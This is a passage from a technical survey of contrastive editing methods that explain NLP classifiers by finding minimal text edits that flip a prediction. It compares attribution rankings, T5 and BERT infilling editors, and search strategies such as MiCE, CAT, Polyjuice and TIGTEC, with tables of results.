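Gradient masking made edits 25% to 33% smaller than random masking did, and on RACE it also succeeded much more often. However, Ross and colleagues describe the random version as a change to how they masked text when training the editor. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training the editor on the kind of gap it later fills, rather than from choosing better words during the search.

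Bhan and colleagues varied how their search ranks the words to change. On film reviews of up to 100 words, their method changed 9.4% of the words on average when it chose them at random, 4.2% when it used attention and 4.4% when it used SHAP. The success rates were 92.0%, 96.2% and 95.6%, respectively. Edits were much larger with random choice, but the figures come from an automatic search for good settings, run on only 20 texts. Other settings varied at the same time, so the three groups may not be fully comparable.

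Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh made the most direct comparison of attribution methods. They masked the 10% of tokens that each method ranked highest, had an editor fill the gaps, and raised the share by 10 points at a time until the label changed or the share reached 50%. They used two versions of the small language model Gemma-2b as classifiers, one trained on the task and one trained only to follow instructions in general. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked over 200 texts per dataset when the smallest of their three editors filled the gaps. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, and AG News consists of short news items on four topics.

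| Ranking | SST-2, task-trained | IMDB, task-trained | AG News, task-trained | SST-2, general | IMDB, general | AG News, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
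| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

For the task-trained classifier, the gradient norm needed the least masking on both sentiment datasets, and erasure needed only slightly more. Erasure is signed, like gradient × input, so the norm's lack of a sign can't be the main reason it beat gradient × input. Gradient × input probably did worse because it only estimates the effect of setting a whole embedding to zero, which erasure measures. The estimate uses the slope at the starting point, which can be inaccurate for such a large change.

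On AG News, rankings hardly helped, and no method consistently beat random choice. One likely reason is that many words in a news item indicate its topic, so changing a few of them isn't enough. The general model also gained little from any ranking.

These percentages measure how much of a text was masked, which can be more than was edited, because the editor can fill a gap with the original word. A text whose label never changes also counts as 50%, so a method that succeeds at 20% on half the texts and fails on the rest would average 35%.

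The poor results for integrated gradients and KernelSHAP (the sampled version of SHAP) may be due to how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran them. They used only five steps for integrated gradients. For both methods, they rescaled the two labels' scores separately before subtracting one from the other, which can distort the difference. Bhan and colleagues' results suggest that SHAP can do much better than random choice.

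In *FitCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) gave a large language model the words that each attribution method ranked highest and asked it to write the edit. No method was consistently best. With Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model they tested, SHAP's words led to the smallest edits on SST-2 (0.22, against 0.34 for the gradient) and the largest on AG News (0.74 against 0.21). The rankings came from one classifier, BERT, but the language model judged whether the label had changed. This makes it a weak test of attribution, because the words that matter to BERT may not matter to Qwen.

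*FitCF* also measures how far BERT's confidence falls when the top-ranked words are deleted. LIME and SHAP did much better than the gradient on this test, but the test favours them because both compute their scores by deleting words. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between such faithfulness scores and the quality of the edits. But they ranked only four attribution methods, and two random rankings of four items agree perfectly one time in 24. They also checked several faithfulness measures on two datasets, so one perfect match by chance is not surprising.

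For a classifier trained on its task, the gradient norm is the best default when the weights are available, because it takes little compute and did best in the most direct test. When the weights are unavailable, leave-one-out is a reasonable choice for short texts.

### What a ranking leaves out

A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, but replacing a word changes the embedding a lot. In the toy case, suppose "dull" has the embedding (−1, −0.5). Replacing "gripping" with "dull" changes the two numbers by −2 and −1.5, so the gradient predicts that the positive logit will fall by 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.1. The actual fall could be much larger or smaller, because the gradient changes between the two embeddings.

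The ranking can also go out of date after the first replacement, because the gradients depend on every word in the text. Bhan and colleagues found little benefit in recalculating the scores at each step. Their method changed 5.8% of the words with recalculation and 5.9% without it. The success rate rose from 93.6% to 95.4% with recalculation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

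The lower part of a token ranking is probably the least reliable. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the measured effects of editing tokens in two recent language models. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens have scores so small that noise dominates them. A method that masks half a text therefore chooses many of its tokens almost at random.

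Scores for single tokens also can't show which words have to change together. The gradient of "bad" in "not bad" depends on "not", because the classifier processes the whole phrase, but the ranking has no entry for the pair. SHAP divides credit fairly between "superb" and "gripping", but two scores of 0.35 don't show that replacing only one of the words wouldn't change the label. This problem is worse in reading tests, where the answer depends on how words in the question relate to words in the passage.

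A ranking shows which words the classifier is sensitive to, but not what to replace them with. *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks* (2020) gives the example of a positive text in which the important word is "best". An attribution method can highlight "best", but only an edit shows that replacing it with "dreadful" makes the label negative. Taking the L1 norm of the gradient also discards its direction, which is the only information the gradient contains about a replacement, so the editor has to find the new words itself.

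## Filling the gaps with a language model

After a ranking determines which words to change, the editor generates their replacements. Most editors are one of two kinds of masked language model, which differ in how much text they can put into a gap.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills each mask with exactly one token, so it can't replace a phrase with a longer one unless someone adds masks. When it fills several masks in one run, it computes the probabilities for each mask separately, so the most likely fillers may not fit together. In "We flew to ___ ___", both "New York" and "Los Angeles" are plausible, but choosing the two words independently could produce "New Angeles".

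T5 fills whole spans. A numbered placeholder, called a sentinel token, stands for each run of missing tokens. The network then writes the contents of all the gaps in order, repeating each sentinel to show which gap comes next. For "The (gap 0) was superb and I (gap 1) minute", the output that restores the original is "(gap 0) acting (gap 1) loved every". A gap can receive any number of tokens, or none. If x̃ is the masked text and s₁, …, s_T are the output tokens, then

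p(s | x̃) = Π p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, x̃)

Each filler can therefore fit the fillers before it, but not the ones after it.

### Why the editor needs the contrast label

Both networks learn by restoring text that people wrote. This hinders contrastive editing, because the words around a gap usually show what the writer meant. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "It is ___ great for kids". Models given no instruction about the kind of change filled the gap with "also" or "fun and", which keep the meaning, rather than "not".

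Probability theory shows how large the problem is. If w is a filler, c is the text around the gap and y is the label, then

p(w | c) = Σ_y p(w | c, y) · p(y | c)

Suppose the rest of a review makes it 95% likely that the writer liked the film. An editor without the label will write a filler typical of negative reviews about one time in 20. In 15 attempts, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Masking more of the review removes evidence for the original label, which raises that chance, but it also makes the edit larger. An editor given the contrast label y′ samples from p(w | c, y′) instead, so it can write negative fillers while most of the praise remains.

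### Training an editor on labels

Ross and colleagues' method, MiCE, uses the base version of T5 as its editor. They train it on the same texts as the classifier, holding out a quarter to check progress. In each text they mask a random share of the tokens, between 20% and 55%, choosing those with the highest gradient scores, and put the label in front. T5 learns to restore the missing text. Training stops when the loss on the held-out texts stops falling, or after ten passes through the data.

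The start of one formatted input, from the newsgroup task, looks like this:

label: misc. input: (gap 0), you sent your (gap 1) to the (gap 2), but the (gap 3) your return (gap 4) …

Gap 0 hides the name "Michael" and gap 2 hides "bmw mailing list". The post's eight gaps hide 11 of its 40 words. During training, the label in front is the original text's label, so the editor learns which fillers go with which label. To make an edit, Ross and colleagues replace it with the contrast label and leave the rest of the format unchanged. For the reading test, the input also contains the question, the target answer and all the options, but only the passage has gaps.

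The training labels can be the true ones or, for users who have no labelled data, the classifier's own predictions. The choice made little difference. On film reviews, minimality was 0.185 with true labels and 0.173 with predictions. On the reading test, the flip rate was 94.5% with true labels and 91.5% with predictions, perhaps because that classifier misclassified about a tenth of its own training data.

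Leaving the label out made much more difference. Ross and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using the classifier's predictions as training labels:

| Label in training | Label when editing | Flip rate | Minimality | Fluency (target 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.994 | 0.369 | 0.966 |
| No | Yes | 0.997 | 0.362 | 0.967 |
| Yes | No | 0.999 | 0.327 | 0.968 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.981 |

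The label helped a lot only when it was present in both stages. This makes sense, because an editor trained without labels has not learned to connect the word "negative" at the start of an input with particular fillers.

T5 with no extra training scored 0.360 on minimality, as good as an editor trained on film reviews without labels. Practice with the language of film reviews therefore seems to contribute almost nothing, and nearly all of the improvement comes from learning which words go with which label. On newsgroup posts, the untrained editor made much larger edits than the trained one (0.418 against 0.261) and had a lower flip rate (94.1% against 99.2%). The reading test has no such comparison because untrained T5 did not produce usable fillers for inputs formatted as multiple-choice questions.

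Even the worst of these editors changed over 99% of the film review predictions. Ross and colleagues attribute this to their search, which tries so many candidates that one usually works. A better editor lets the search succeed with less of the text masked, so the quality of the editor affects minimality much more than flip rate.

### When there are too many gaps

At high masking shares, T5 sometimes outputs the sentinels in the wrong order, so there is no way to tell which filler belongs in which gap. Ross and colleagues noticed that this tended to happen after the 28th sentinel. They attribute it to the difference between their masking shares, which go up to 55%, and the 15% that T5's developers used in its original training.

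The number of gaps is probably the more direct cause. T5's original training used inputs of 512 tokens and hid spans of three tokens on average, or about 28 gaps per input, so few or no training inputs had more gaps than that. Masking 55% of a 230-token review at random leaves about 57 gaps.

Ross and colleagues' first remedy is to merge neighbouring gaps separated by only one or two tokens, which leaves fewer gaps but means that the editor also has to rewrite the tokens in between. If the output still breaks down, they keep the fillers that came out in the right order and put the original text back into the remaining gaps. They then run the classifier on these partly edited texts. If one of them gets the contrast label, they use it as the edit. Otherwise, they take the three with the highest probability of that label and have the editor write five new versions of each.

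### Which gap to fill first

T5 fills gaps from left to right, but contrastive editing gives no reason to prefer that order. Ten gaps can be filled in more than 3.6 million orders, too many to compare. *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) presents RELITC, a method that chooses the order based on the editor's certainty. The central bank employees rated RELITC's edits the most fluent of the three they saw.

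RELITC trains its editor much as MiCE does, with the predicted label in front and between 20% and 55% of the tokens masked. But the editor is BERT, which has half as many parameters as MiCE's T5, and the ranking comes from integrated gradients. To fill the gaps, BERT computes a probability distribution pᵢ for every gap i, and the program calculates each distribution's entropy:

Hᵢ = −Σ_w pᵢ(w) log pᵢ(w)

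Entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. The program chooses the gap with the lowest entropy, fills it by sampling from BERT's distribution for that gap, and runs BERT again on the new text. It repeats these steps until no gaps remain.

Suppose BERT has to fill the gaps in "The acting was ___ and I ___ every minute", with the label "negative" in front. For the first gap, it gives "dull" and "poor" a probability of 0.3 each, and "awful" and "wooden" 0.2 each. For the second, it gives "hated" 0.9 and "endured" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the entropies are 1.37 and 0.33, so the second gap has lower entropy and is filled first. BERT can then use the word "hated" to predict the adjective. Filling from left to right would have chosen the adjective before the verb.

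Betti and colleagues report that this order gives more fluent text than left-to-right filling, especially in long texts. They also report that RELITC makes smaller edits than MiCE and finds them faster, with comparable fluency. The edits may be smaller partly because RELITC can only replace each masked token with one other token. In the question about the pillowcase "that is not in use", it could replace "not" with "still" but could not delete the word.

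### A mask that the classifier learns

*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) keeps MiCE's kind of editor, using a smaller version of T5, but replaces the gradient ranking with a trained classifier called a rationaliser. The rationaliser first gives each token a 0 or a 1, then predicts the label using only the tokens marked 1. For a text of n tokens, a budget B limits it to B · n tokens, rounded up, so with a budget of 30% it can use at most 69 tokens of a 230-token review. The tokens marked 1 become the gaps for the editor to fill.

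This approach saves a lot of computation because it doesn't need a search for the right masking share. However, the mask shows which words the rationaliser relies on, so it is a good basis for explaining the rationaliser's own predictions but not those of another, existing classifier.

Treviso and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews. They measured validity as the share of edited reviews that a separate classifier gave the intended label. The original reviews had a perplexity of 66.5.

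| Method | Validity | Distance / original length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE with search | 72.1% | 0.20 | 76.7 |
| MiCE, 30% masked | 76.8% | 0.39 | 79.4 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.2% | 0.65 | 89.9 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.8% | 0.33 | 67.3 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 93.2% | 0.66 | 50.7 |

CREST reaches its highest validity with edits whose distance is about two thirds of the review's length. Human editors reached 93.4% validity with a distance of only 0.14. The text CREST produces with these larger edits is also considerably more predictable than the original reviews. Such edits may be useful as training data, but they explain little, because a reader can't tell which of the many changes mattered.

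MiCE searches for an edit that changes the output of one particular classifier, and a different classifier may respond to different words. Its low validity is therefore not necessarily a fault when the edit serves as an explanation, but an edit that works on only one classifier is much less useful as training data.

CREST can also discard edits that don't change the rationaliser's own prediction. With 30% of the text masked, this filtering raised validity from 75.8% to 86.4% on film reviews and from 75.5% to 96.4% on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. However, it leaves some inputs with no edit.

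### Leaving the direction to the classifier

Some methods use a masked language model as released. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that the words it fills in often lack the desired properties, so users have to filter them. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2022) builds this filtering into its method, CAT. CAT masks one important word, uses BERT to propose the k most likely replacements, and scores every resulting text. It also tries inserting a word on either side of an important word. The best texts go into the next round, where CAT changes another word.

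The score uses 42 attribute classifiers, each of which measures how strongly a text relates to a topic such as medicine or hockey. Chemmengath and colleagues trained them on news headlines and newsgroup posts. If ζᵢ is the score for topic i, f_j is the explained classifier's output for label j, and y is the original label, CAT looks for the x′ that maximises

maxᵢ |ζᵢ(x′) − ζᵢ(x)| − β · A + λ · max_{j≠y} [f_j(x′) − f_y(x)] + η · p_LM(x′) − ν · d(x, x′)

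Here A is the number of topics whose score changes by more than a threshold, p_LM is the text's likelihood under BERT, and d is the word-level edit distance. The first two terms favour an edit that clearly changes at least one topic but not many. The third rewards a change of label, and the last two reward fluency and a small edit distance. Chemmengath and colleagues chose the weights β = 3, λ = 5, η = 1 and ν = 2 by inspecting explanations for 50 examples.

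CAT shows the user the edit and the topics that changed. In the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders", it replaced "file" with "tax", which changed the label from science and technology to business. It listed the topic changes as more entertainment, more politics and less cryptography. Some lists are harder to make sense of. When CAT replaced "chrome" with "rust" in a pair of sentences about a sink, it listed space as an added topic, which Chemmengath and colleagues justify by saying that rust matters in space exploration. They admit that news topics often don't help explain sentiment classifiers.

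CAT's edits were nonetheless much smaller than MiCE's. The table gives edit distance divided by length, averaged over the successful edits to 500 test texts per dataset:

| Dataset | CAT, untrained BERT | MiCE, trained T5 | MiCE, untrained T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News headlines (4 labels) | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Yelp reviews (2 labels) | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia entries (14 labels) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
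| SNLI sentence pairs (3 labels) | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

CAT also changed every label, while MiCE changed only 81% on DBpedia. This is partly because CAT accepts any new label, whereas MiCE has to reach a specified one. But that can't explain the result on Yelp, which has only two labels. A more likely reason is that CAT changes one word at a time and checks each change with the classifier, so it can stop after a single word. On short texts, this kind of search seems to matter more than training the editor. It may work less well on long reviews, where many words support the original label and CAT would need a separate round for each change.

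Across two user studies, 75 participants guessed the original label more accurately from CAT's explanations than from those of the competing methods, including MiCE. CAT took about twice as long as MiCE to find an edit, not counting the time to train MiCE's editor.

### A general-purpose editor

Polyjuice generates its edits without using the classifier at all. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, some of which came from people's edits. Each training example contains, in order, the original sentence, a control code that names the kind of change, the new sentence with blanks, and the words that fill the blanks. For "It is great for kids" and the code "negation", the blanked sentence might be "It is ___ great for ___" and the fillers "not" and "children". GPT-2 only uses earlier text, but the original and blanked sentences both come before the fillers, so the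 fillers can depend on the words on either side of a blank.

The eight codes cover negation, changing a quantity, moving phrases around, swapping a single word, rewording a phrase, inserting text, deleting text and restructuring the sentence. Users can choose the code and the blanks themselves or leave both to the model. The codes raised the success rate for some kinds of change by as much as 42%.

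Polyjuice's input includes the original words as well as the masked text. When Wu and colleagues removed "for kids" from "It is great for kids", T5 produced "idea" and "to meet you", while Polyjuice produced "for any audience". Like T5, MiCE's editor doesn't receive the original words, so it can't use them to find a replacement that is close in meaning.

However, control codes don't let users choose the label of the edited text. Negating a sentence often changes its sentiment, but no code turns a news article about politics into one about sport. *AutoCAD* (2022) points out that people still have to label Polyjuice's outputs before training a model on them. When people labelled outputs for three tasks, between 40% and 63% of the edited texts had the same true label as the original. To explain a classifier, users have to generate many edits and keep those that change its prediction. *Post-hoc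 Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions how well these edits reflect the classifier, since it is only used to filter them.

The filtering can take some effort. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) generated 16 Polyjuice edits per text, ranked them, and repeated the process up to five times when none was acceptable. The researchers also had to delete leftover blank markers from some outputs. Long texts are also difficult for a model trained on sentences. In Treviso and colleagues' comparison, Polyjuice's edited film reviews averaged 95 tokens, about half the length of the originals, and their validity was only 37%.

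One trained Polyjuice model can edit sentences from many tasks. Bhan and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they object that it needs examples of successful edits for training, which don't exist for every task. But Wu and colleagues themselves suspect that Polyjuice lacks the specialist knowledge to find the changes that matter in a particular task. For sentence pairs and duplicate questions, they found that adding randomly chosen Polyjuice edits to the training data might help no more than adding the same number of ordinary examples.

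### What label training costs

Training the editor on labels halved the size of MiCE's edits to film reviews, but it requires a large set of texts from the same task. The labels are easier to get, since the classifier can supply them. Ross, Marasović and Peters provide the code for *Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* and trained editors for their three datasets. Anyone with a different task has to train a new editor, which may be impossible if the classifier's owner doesn't release the data and similar texts are scarce.

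A label-trained editor also learns any patterns that connect words and labels in its training data, including those unrelated to meaning. Negative film reviews often end with a low score, so the editor learns to write "4/10" after the label "negative". The classifier does respond to that score, but the editor proposed changing it, so the edit reflects patterns learned by both models. Wu and colleagues argue that Polyjuice, which they did not train on the target task, is "less liable to merely replicate what is already there". However, Polyjuice has its own biases, and in some contexts it writes negative words slightly more often than positive ones.

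Which habits are preferable depends on the purpose. An editor trained on the classifier's own data is good at finding shortcuts the classifier learned from that data, because it tends to propose the same patterns. It is less likely to propose changes that would be unexpected given that data. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a classifier labeled two questions about helping a depressed friend as duplicates, and SHAP gave the word "friend" little weight. When Polyjuice replaced "friend" with "woman" in one of the questions, the classifier no longer labeled them as duplicates.

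## Searching for the smallest edit that flips the prediction

Even with a good ranking and a good editor, a method must still choose how many words to mask and which of the editor's proposals to develop further. These choices strongly affect the size of the final edit. The earliest search considered here only deleted words, so it needed no editor.

### Deleting words until the label changes

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, looked for a set of words whose deletion would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as adult content. The classifier used word counts and ignored word order, so deleting a word just set its count to zero, and broken grammar couldn't affect the result.

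Testing every set of words takes too long. A page with 230 different words has 26,335 pairs of words and about 2 million sets of three. Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC, first deletes each word on its own and records the classifier's score. Then, for up to 30 steps, it takes whichever word or combination has moved the score furthest toward a different label and tries deleting each other word along with it. When a combination changes the label, SEDC records it and skips all larger combinations that contain it. For 230 words, this takes at most about 7,100 runs of the classifier. The search is mostly greedy, meaning it takes the best next step without looking further ahead, but it can return to an earlier combination if progress stalls.

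For a linear classifier with two labels, which adds up a contribution from each word, SEDC's first result always deletes as few words as possible. Suppose a film review gets 2 points for "superb", 1.5 for "gripping", 1 for "warm" and −0.5 for "slow", plus a constant of −1, and the label is positive if the total is above 0. The total is 3. Deleting "superb" leaves 1, and deleting "gripping" as well leaves −0.5, which changes the label. No single deletion could change it, because the total must fall by at least 3 and the largest contribution is 2. The general proof also relies on the fact that no set of k words can lower the score more than the k words with the largest contributions.

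The guarantee doesn't hold for non-linear classifiers, which include all the neural networks discussed here. In the earlier example, the probability of "positive" is 0.9 if a review contains "superb" or "gripping" and 0.2 if it contains neither. If deleting "warm" lowers the 0.9 to 0.85, SEDC starts with "warm", because deleting "superb" or "gripping" alone has no effect. It can end up deleting all three words, although deleting "superb" and "gripping" would have been enough.

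Martens and Provost therefore added a step that checks whether part of a combination also flips the prediction, but they never saw a case that needed it. They also tried replacing several words in a combination with fewer other words. This shortened fewer than 1% of the combinations, by one word each, and took up to two hours per combination. Greedy search apparently loses little on their classifiers, but those classifiers ignored word order, and a network that processes "not bad" as a phrase may be harder to search.

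Deletion also works in only one direction. Martens and Provost's classifier labels a page "not adult" by default, unless it finds enough evidence of adult content. Deleting that evidence is enough to change the label from "adult" to "not adult", but explaining why a page was not labelled "adult" would usually require adding words. Sentiment labels have a similar problem, because removing the praise from a positive review does not necessarily make it negative.

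### How MiCE searches

MiCE has an editor, so it can add evidence for the contrast label as well as remove evidence against it. It uses binary search, which repeatedly halves an interval, to look for a small masking share that works. If no share works, it uses beam search to carry the three most promising texts into another round. With the settings that Ross and colleagues used, the procedure is as follows:

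```
beam = [original text]
repeat for at most 3 rounds:
    candidates = []
    for each text t in beam:
        rank the tokens of t by gradient
        low = 0, high = 55
        repeat 4 times:
            share = (low + high) / 2
            mask the highest-ranked share% of tokens in t
            give the editor the masked text and the contrast label
            sample 15 edited texts and add them to candidates
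            if any of the 15 gets the contrast label: high = share
            otherwise: low = share
    if any candidate gets the contrast label:
        return the successful candidate closest to the original
    beam = the 3 candidates with the highest probability
           of the contrast label
report failure
```

Ross and colleagues write that the search stops as soon as an edit flips the prediction, and that they report the smallest edit when several do. These statements are consistent if the search checks for successful edits at the end of a round, as it does here.

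The 15 samples differ because the editor picks each token at random from the 30 most probable at that position. It leaves out the least likely of these if the others already cover 95% of the probability.

The table shows one possible first round for a 230-token film review.

| Interval | Share tried | Tokens masked | Any of 15 samples successful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–55% | 27.5% | 63 | Yes |
| 0–27.5% | 13.75% | 32 | No |
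| 13.75–27.5% | 20.6% | 47 | Yes |
| 13.75–20.6% | 17.2% | 40 | Last attempt |

Four attempts divide the range into 16 steps of about 3.4 percentage points. Trying all 15 shares between those steps would take 225 candidates, whereas binary search takes 60. The last share tried can be anywhere from 3.4%, if every attempt succeeds, to 51.6%, if every attempt fails, so the search never reaches its limit of 55%. In this review, 3.4% is 8 tokens, but the edit can be smaller because the editor can put the original word back into a gap.

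Each later round extends three texts instead of one, so it produces 180 candidates. Three rounds produce at most 60 + 180 + 180 = 420 candidates, each of which the editor must write and the classifier must check. Ranking the tokens adds only one backward pass per text, or seven in total. An average film review took about 15 seconds to process in 2021, so the 5,000 reviews in the test would take about 21 hours if processed one after another, and measuring fluency would take longer still. Ross and colleagues gave this processing time as the reason for testing only a fifth of the available reviews.

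The classifiers in the experiments were versions of RoBERTa-large, a network similar to BERT. They were correct on 95.9% of film reviews, 85.3% of newsgroup posts and 84% of reading-test questions. MiCE changed between 91.5% and 100% of the labels, and its average edit amounted to about one word in six on film reviews (0.173) and one in three on the reading test (0.331). Ross and colleagues chose the search settings using only 50 film reviews, so different settings might have worked better on the other two tasks.

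Minimality varied widely around those averages. With an editor trained on true labels, average minimality on film reviews was 0.185, but 902 of the 5,000 edits had a minimality of 0.05 or less, so the others must have averaged at least 0.21. Some predictions depend on a few words, while others apparently need a much larger rewrite, though these results alone don't show whether a smaller edit would have worked.

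### Why a smaller edit may exist

Because sampling is random, the search can miss an edit that the editor is able to write. If each sample has a 10% chance of success at some masking share, all 15 fail with probability 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The search then treats that share as too small and tries only larger ones for the rest of the round. If this happens on the first attempt, at 27.5%, the smallest share it can still test is 30.9%.

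Binary search also assumes that if one share works, every larger share does too, which may not be true. T5's output can degrade when there are many gaps, and each extra gap is another place where the editor can write something that supports the original label. A share of 8% might work even though 13.75% doesn't, but the search in the table would never try 8%.

Later rounds probably make these problems worse. If no edit in the first round flips the prediction, the search has already tried rewriting 27.5%, 41.3%, 48.1% and 51.6% of the tokens. The beam then keeps the three candidates with the highest probability of the contrast label, regardless of how much they differ from the original. In these candidates, the editor has probably rewritten about half the tokens. The second round starts from them, and no step in the search undoes earlier changes that have become unnecessary.

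The search also stops after the first successful round, even if another round might have found a smaller edit. CAT's word-by-word search found edits less than half the size of MiCE's, which suggests that many of MiCE's edits are larger than necessary.

### Testing whether every change is necessary

Ross and colleagues suggest a stricter definition of minimality but leave it to future work to find edits that meet it. Suppose an edit consists of a set K of separate changes, and let x_S be the original text with only the changes in S applied. The edit is subset-minimal if

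f(x_K) = y′, and f(x_S) ≠ y′ for every S that contains some but not all of the changes in K

Martens and Provost require the same of their deletions. *Counterfactual explanation algorithms for behavioral and textual data* also requires this, ideally, of its explanations, which are minimal if the label changes only when all the listed features are set to zero.

In the letter to Ann, MiCE replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot" and also changed "town" to "house". To find out whether the second change matters, one can restore "town" and run the classifier again. If the answer is still "on foot", the second change was unnecessary. One can test the first change the same way. With only two changes, these two tests cover every possibility.

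Testing every selection becomes impractical as the number of changes grows. Ten changes have 1,022 smaller selections, and 40 have about 1.1 trillion. Trying to undo each of 40 changes once takes only 40 runs of the classifier. If an undo preserves the contrast label, the program keeps that undo and continues with the remaining changes, until it can't undo any single change without losing the label. This takes at most 820 runs for 40 changes. The editor doesn't have to generate any more text, so the procedure adds little computation to a search like MiCE's.

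This procedure tests a weaker condition, because two changes can be unnecessary together even though neither is unnecessary alone. Suppose a classifier understands negation and labels "It is true that this film is good" positive. An edit makes three changes and produces "It is false that this film is not bad", which the classifier labels negative. Undoing any one of the changes gives a positive text:

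- "It is true that this film is not bad"
- "It is false that this film is bad"
- "It is false that this film is not good"

The edit therefore passes the one-at-a-time test. But undoing two of the changes together gives "It is true that this film is bad", which is negative, so replacing "good" with "bad" was enough to flip the prediction. Real edits will rarely be this contrived, but classifiers that read words in context can produce the same pattern.

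An edit can pass even the full test without being the smallest one possible. In the review "The acting was superb and I loved every minute", replacing "superb" with "dull" and "loved" with "hated" is subset-minimal if the two replacements flip the prediction together but neither does alone. Inserting "not" before "superb" may also flip it, and that edit is smaller. Subset-minimality rules out unnecessary changes within an edit, but not smaller edits that change other words or use different replacements.

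Undoing changes can also damage the grammar. If an edit turns "an excellent film" into "a dull film", the classifier will probably still output "negative" after the program restores "an", which leaves "an dull film". Treating neighbouring changes as one avoids this error, but the program may then keep a change that it could have undone. Grouping changes this way is usually the better compromise when the edit is meant as an explanation.

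### Taking distance into account during the search

Another approach considers the size of the edit while choosing candidates, instead of reducing it afterwards. Bhan and colleagues' method, TIGTEC, searches a tree of texts with the original at its root. At each branch, one important word is masked and a masked language model proposes replacements. TIGTEC chooses which texts to extend using a cost function that balances the probability of the contrast label against the difference in meaning from the original.

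Suppose the search minimizes a score equal to 0.3 times the distance from the original minus the probability of the contrast label. One candidate has a probability of 0.45 and a distance of 0.05, so its score is −0.435. Another has a probability of 0.48 and a distance of 0.40, so its score is −0.36. MiCE would choose the second candidate because its probability is slightly higher, but this search would choose the first, which is much closer to the original. The weight of 0.3 is arbitrary, though, and a larger weight makes the search less likely to take the large steps that some texts need.

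TIGTEC's edits to short film reviews changed only about 4% of the words. This isn't directly comparable with MiCE's 17%, since the reviews were shorter and the classifiers differed. The low figure fits the results for CAT, which also works word by word. Both methods are likely to need many steps on long texts.

Gilo and Markovitch (2024) search in the opposite direction. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, they start from a training text that already has the contrast label and gradually reduce its edit cost with weighted A*, a standard algorithm for finding low-cost paths. For each state n it has reached, weighted A* computes

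priority(n) = g(n) + w · h(n)

where g(n) is the cost so far, h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost and w is a weight of at least 1. The algorithm always extends the state with the lowest value. With w = 1 this is ordinary A*, which finds the cheapest path if h never overestimates the remaining cost. A larger w makes the search favour states that seem close to the goal. It then usually finishes sooner, and the path it finds costs at most w times the minimum. That guarantee covers only the texts the search can construct, so it doesn't rule out a smaller edit that uses other words.

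A search that starts from a text with the contrast label has a successful text to return if time runs out, whereas MiCE can try all 420 candidates and return nothing. However, the starting text may be a poor basis for an explanation. A negative review of another film might contain details about its plot or cast, and any that remain after the search would look like reasons for the prediction. The method also requires texts from the same task, as training MiCE's editor does.

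### MMiCE

The master's thesis *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems* (Benoit Cea, 2026) presents MMiCE, a new version of MiCE. The code that Ross and colleagues released runs on Python 3.7 and needs AllenNLP, a library that its developers no longer maintain. Benoit Cea rewrote the code with current libraries and added mT5, a multilingual version of T5. The tests covered English film reviews, Chilean tweets that a classifier labels as hate speech or not, and Spanish radiology reports.

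On film reviews, MMiCE changed every label with an average minimality of 0.146 using T5 and 0.133 using mT5, compared with 0.173 for MiCE. This isn't good evidence that MMiCE's edits are smaller, because the two studies explained different classifiers. Benoit Cea's thesis also describes the edit distance as a count of characters, while Ross and colleagues count words. The thesis presents 0.173 as MiCE's result with true labels, but that result was 0.185.

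The claimed speed-up is also uncertain. MMiCE took 44 seconds per review with T5, while the original code took 1,254 seconds when Benoit Cea ran it, about 28 times as long. But Ross and colleagues reported about 15 seconds for the same code. Hardware or setup may explain the gap between the two timings of the original code, but without knowing the cause, it is hard to say whether MMiCE is faster.

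#### Reports with several labels

The radiology classifier predicts separately whether a report indicates nodules, condensation or cysts, and any combination is possible, so there is no single alternative label to aim for. MMiCE selects the finding with the highest predicted probability and searches for an edit that reverses that prediction, for instance from "nodules" to "no nodules".

To choose which words to mask, Benoit Cea proposes an "inverse gradient". If p is the probability of the chosen finding and xᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the embedding of token i, the score is

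sᵢ = −Σⱼ ∂p / ∂xᵢⱼ

This is the negative of the signed sum from the earlier discussion of gradients, and it has the same weakness. The thesis also gives conflicting explanations of why the score should help. According to its definition of the method, the words most responsible for the finding get the lowest scores, so the program masks them last. But its discussion of the results attributes the improvement to masking those same words.

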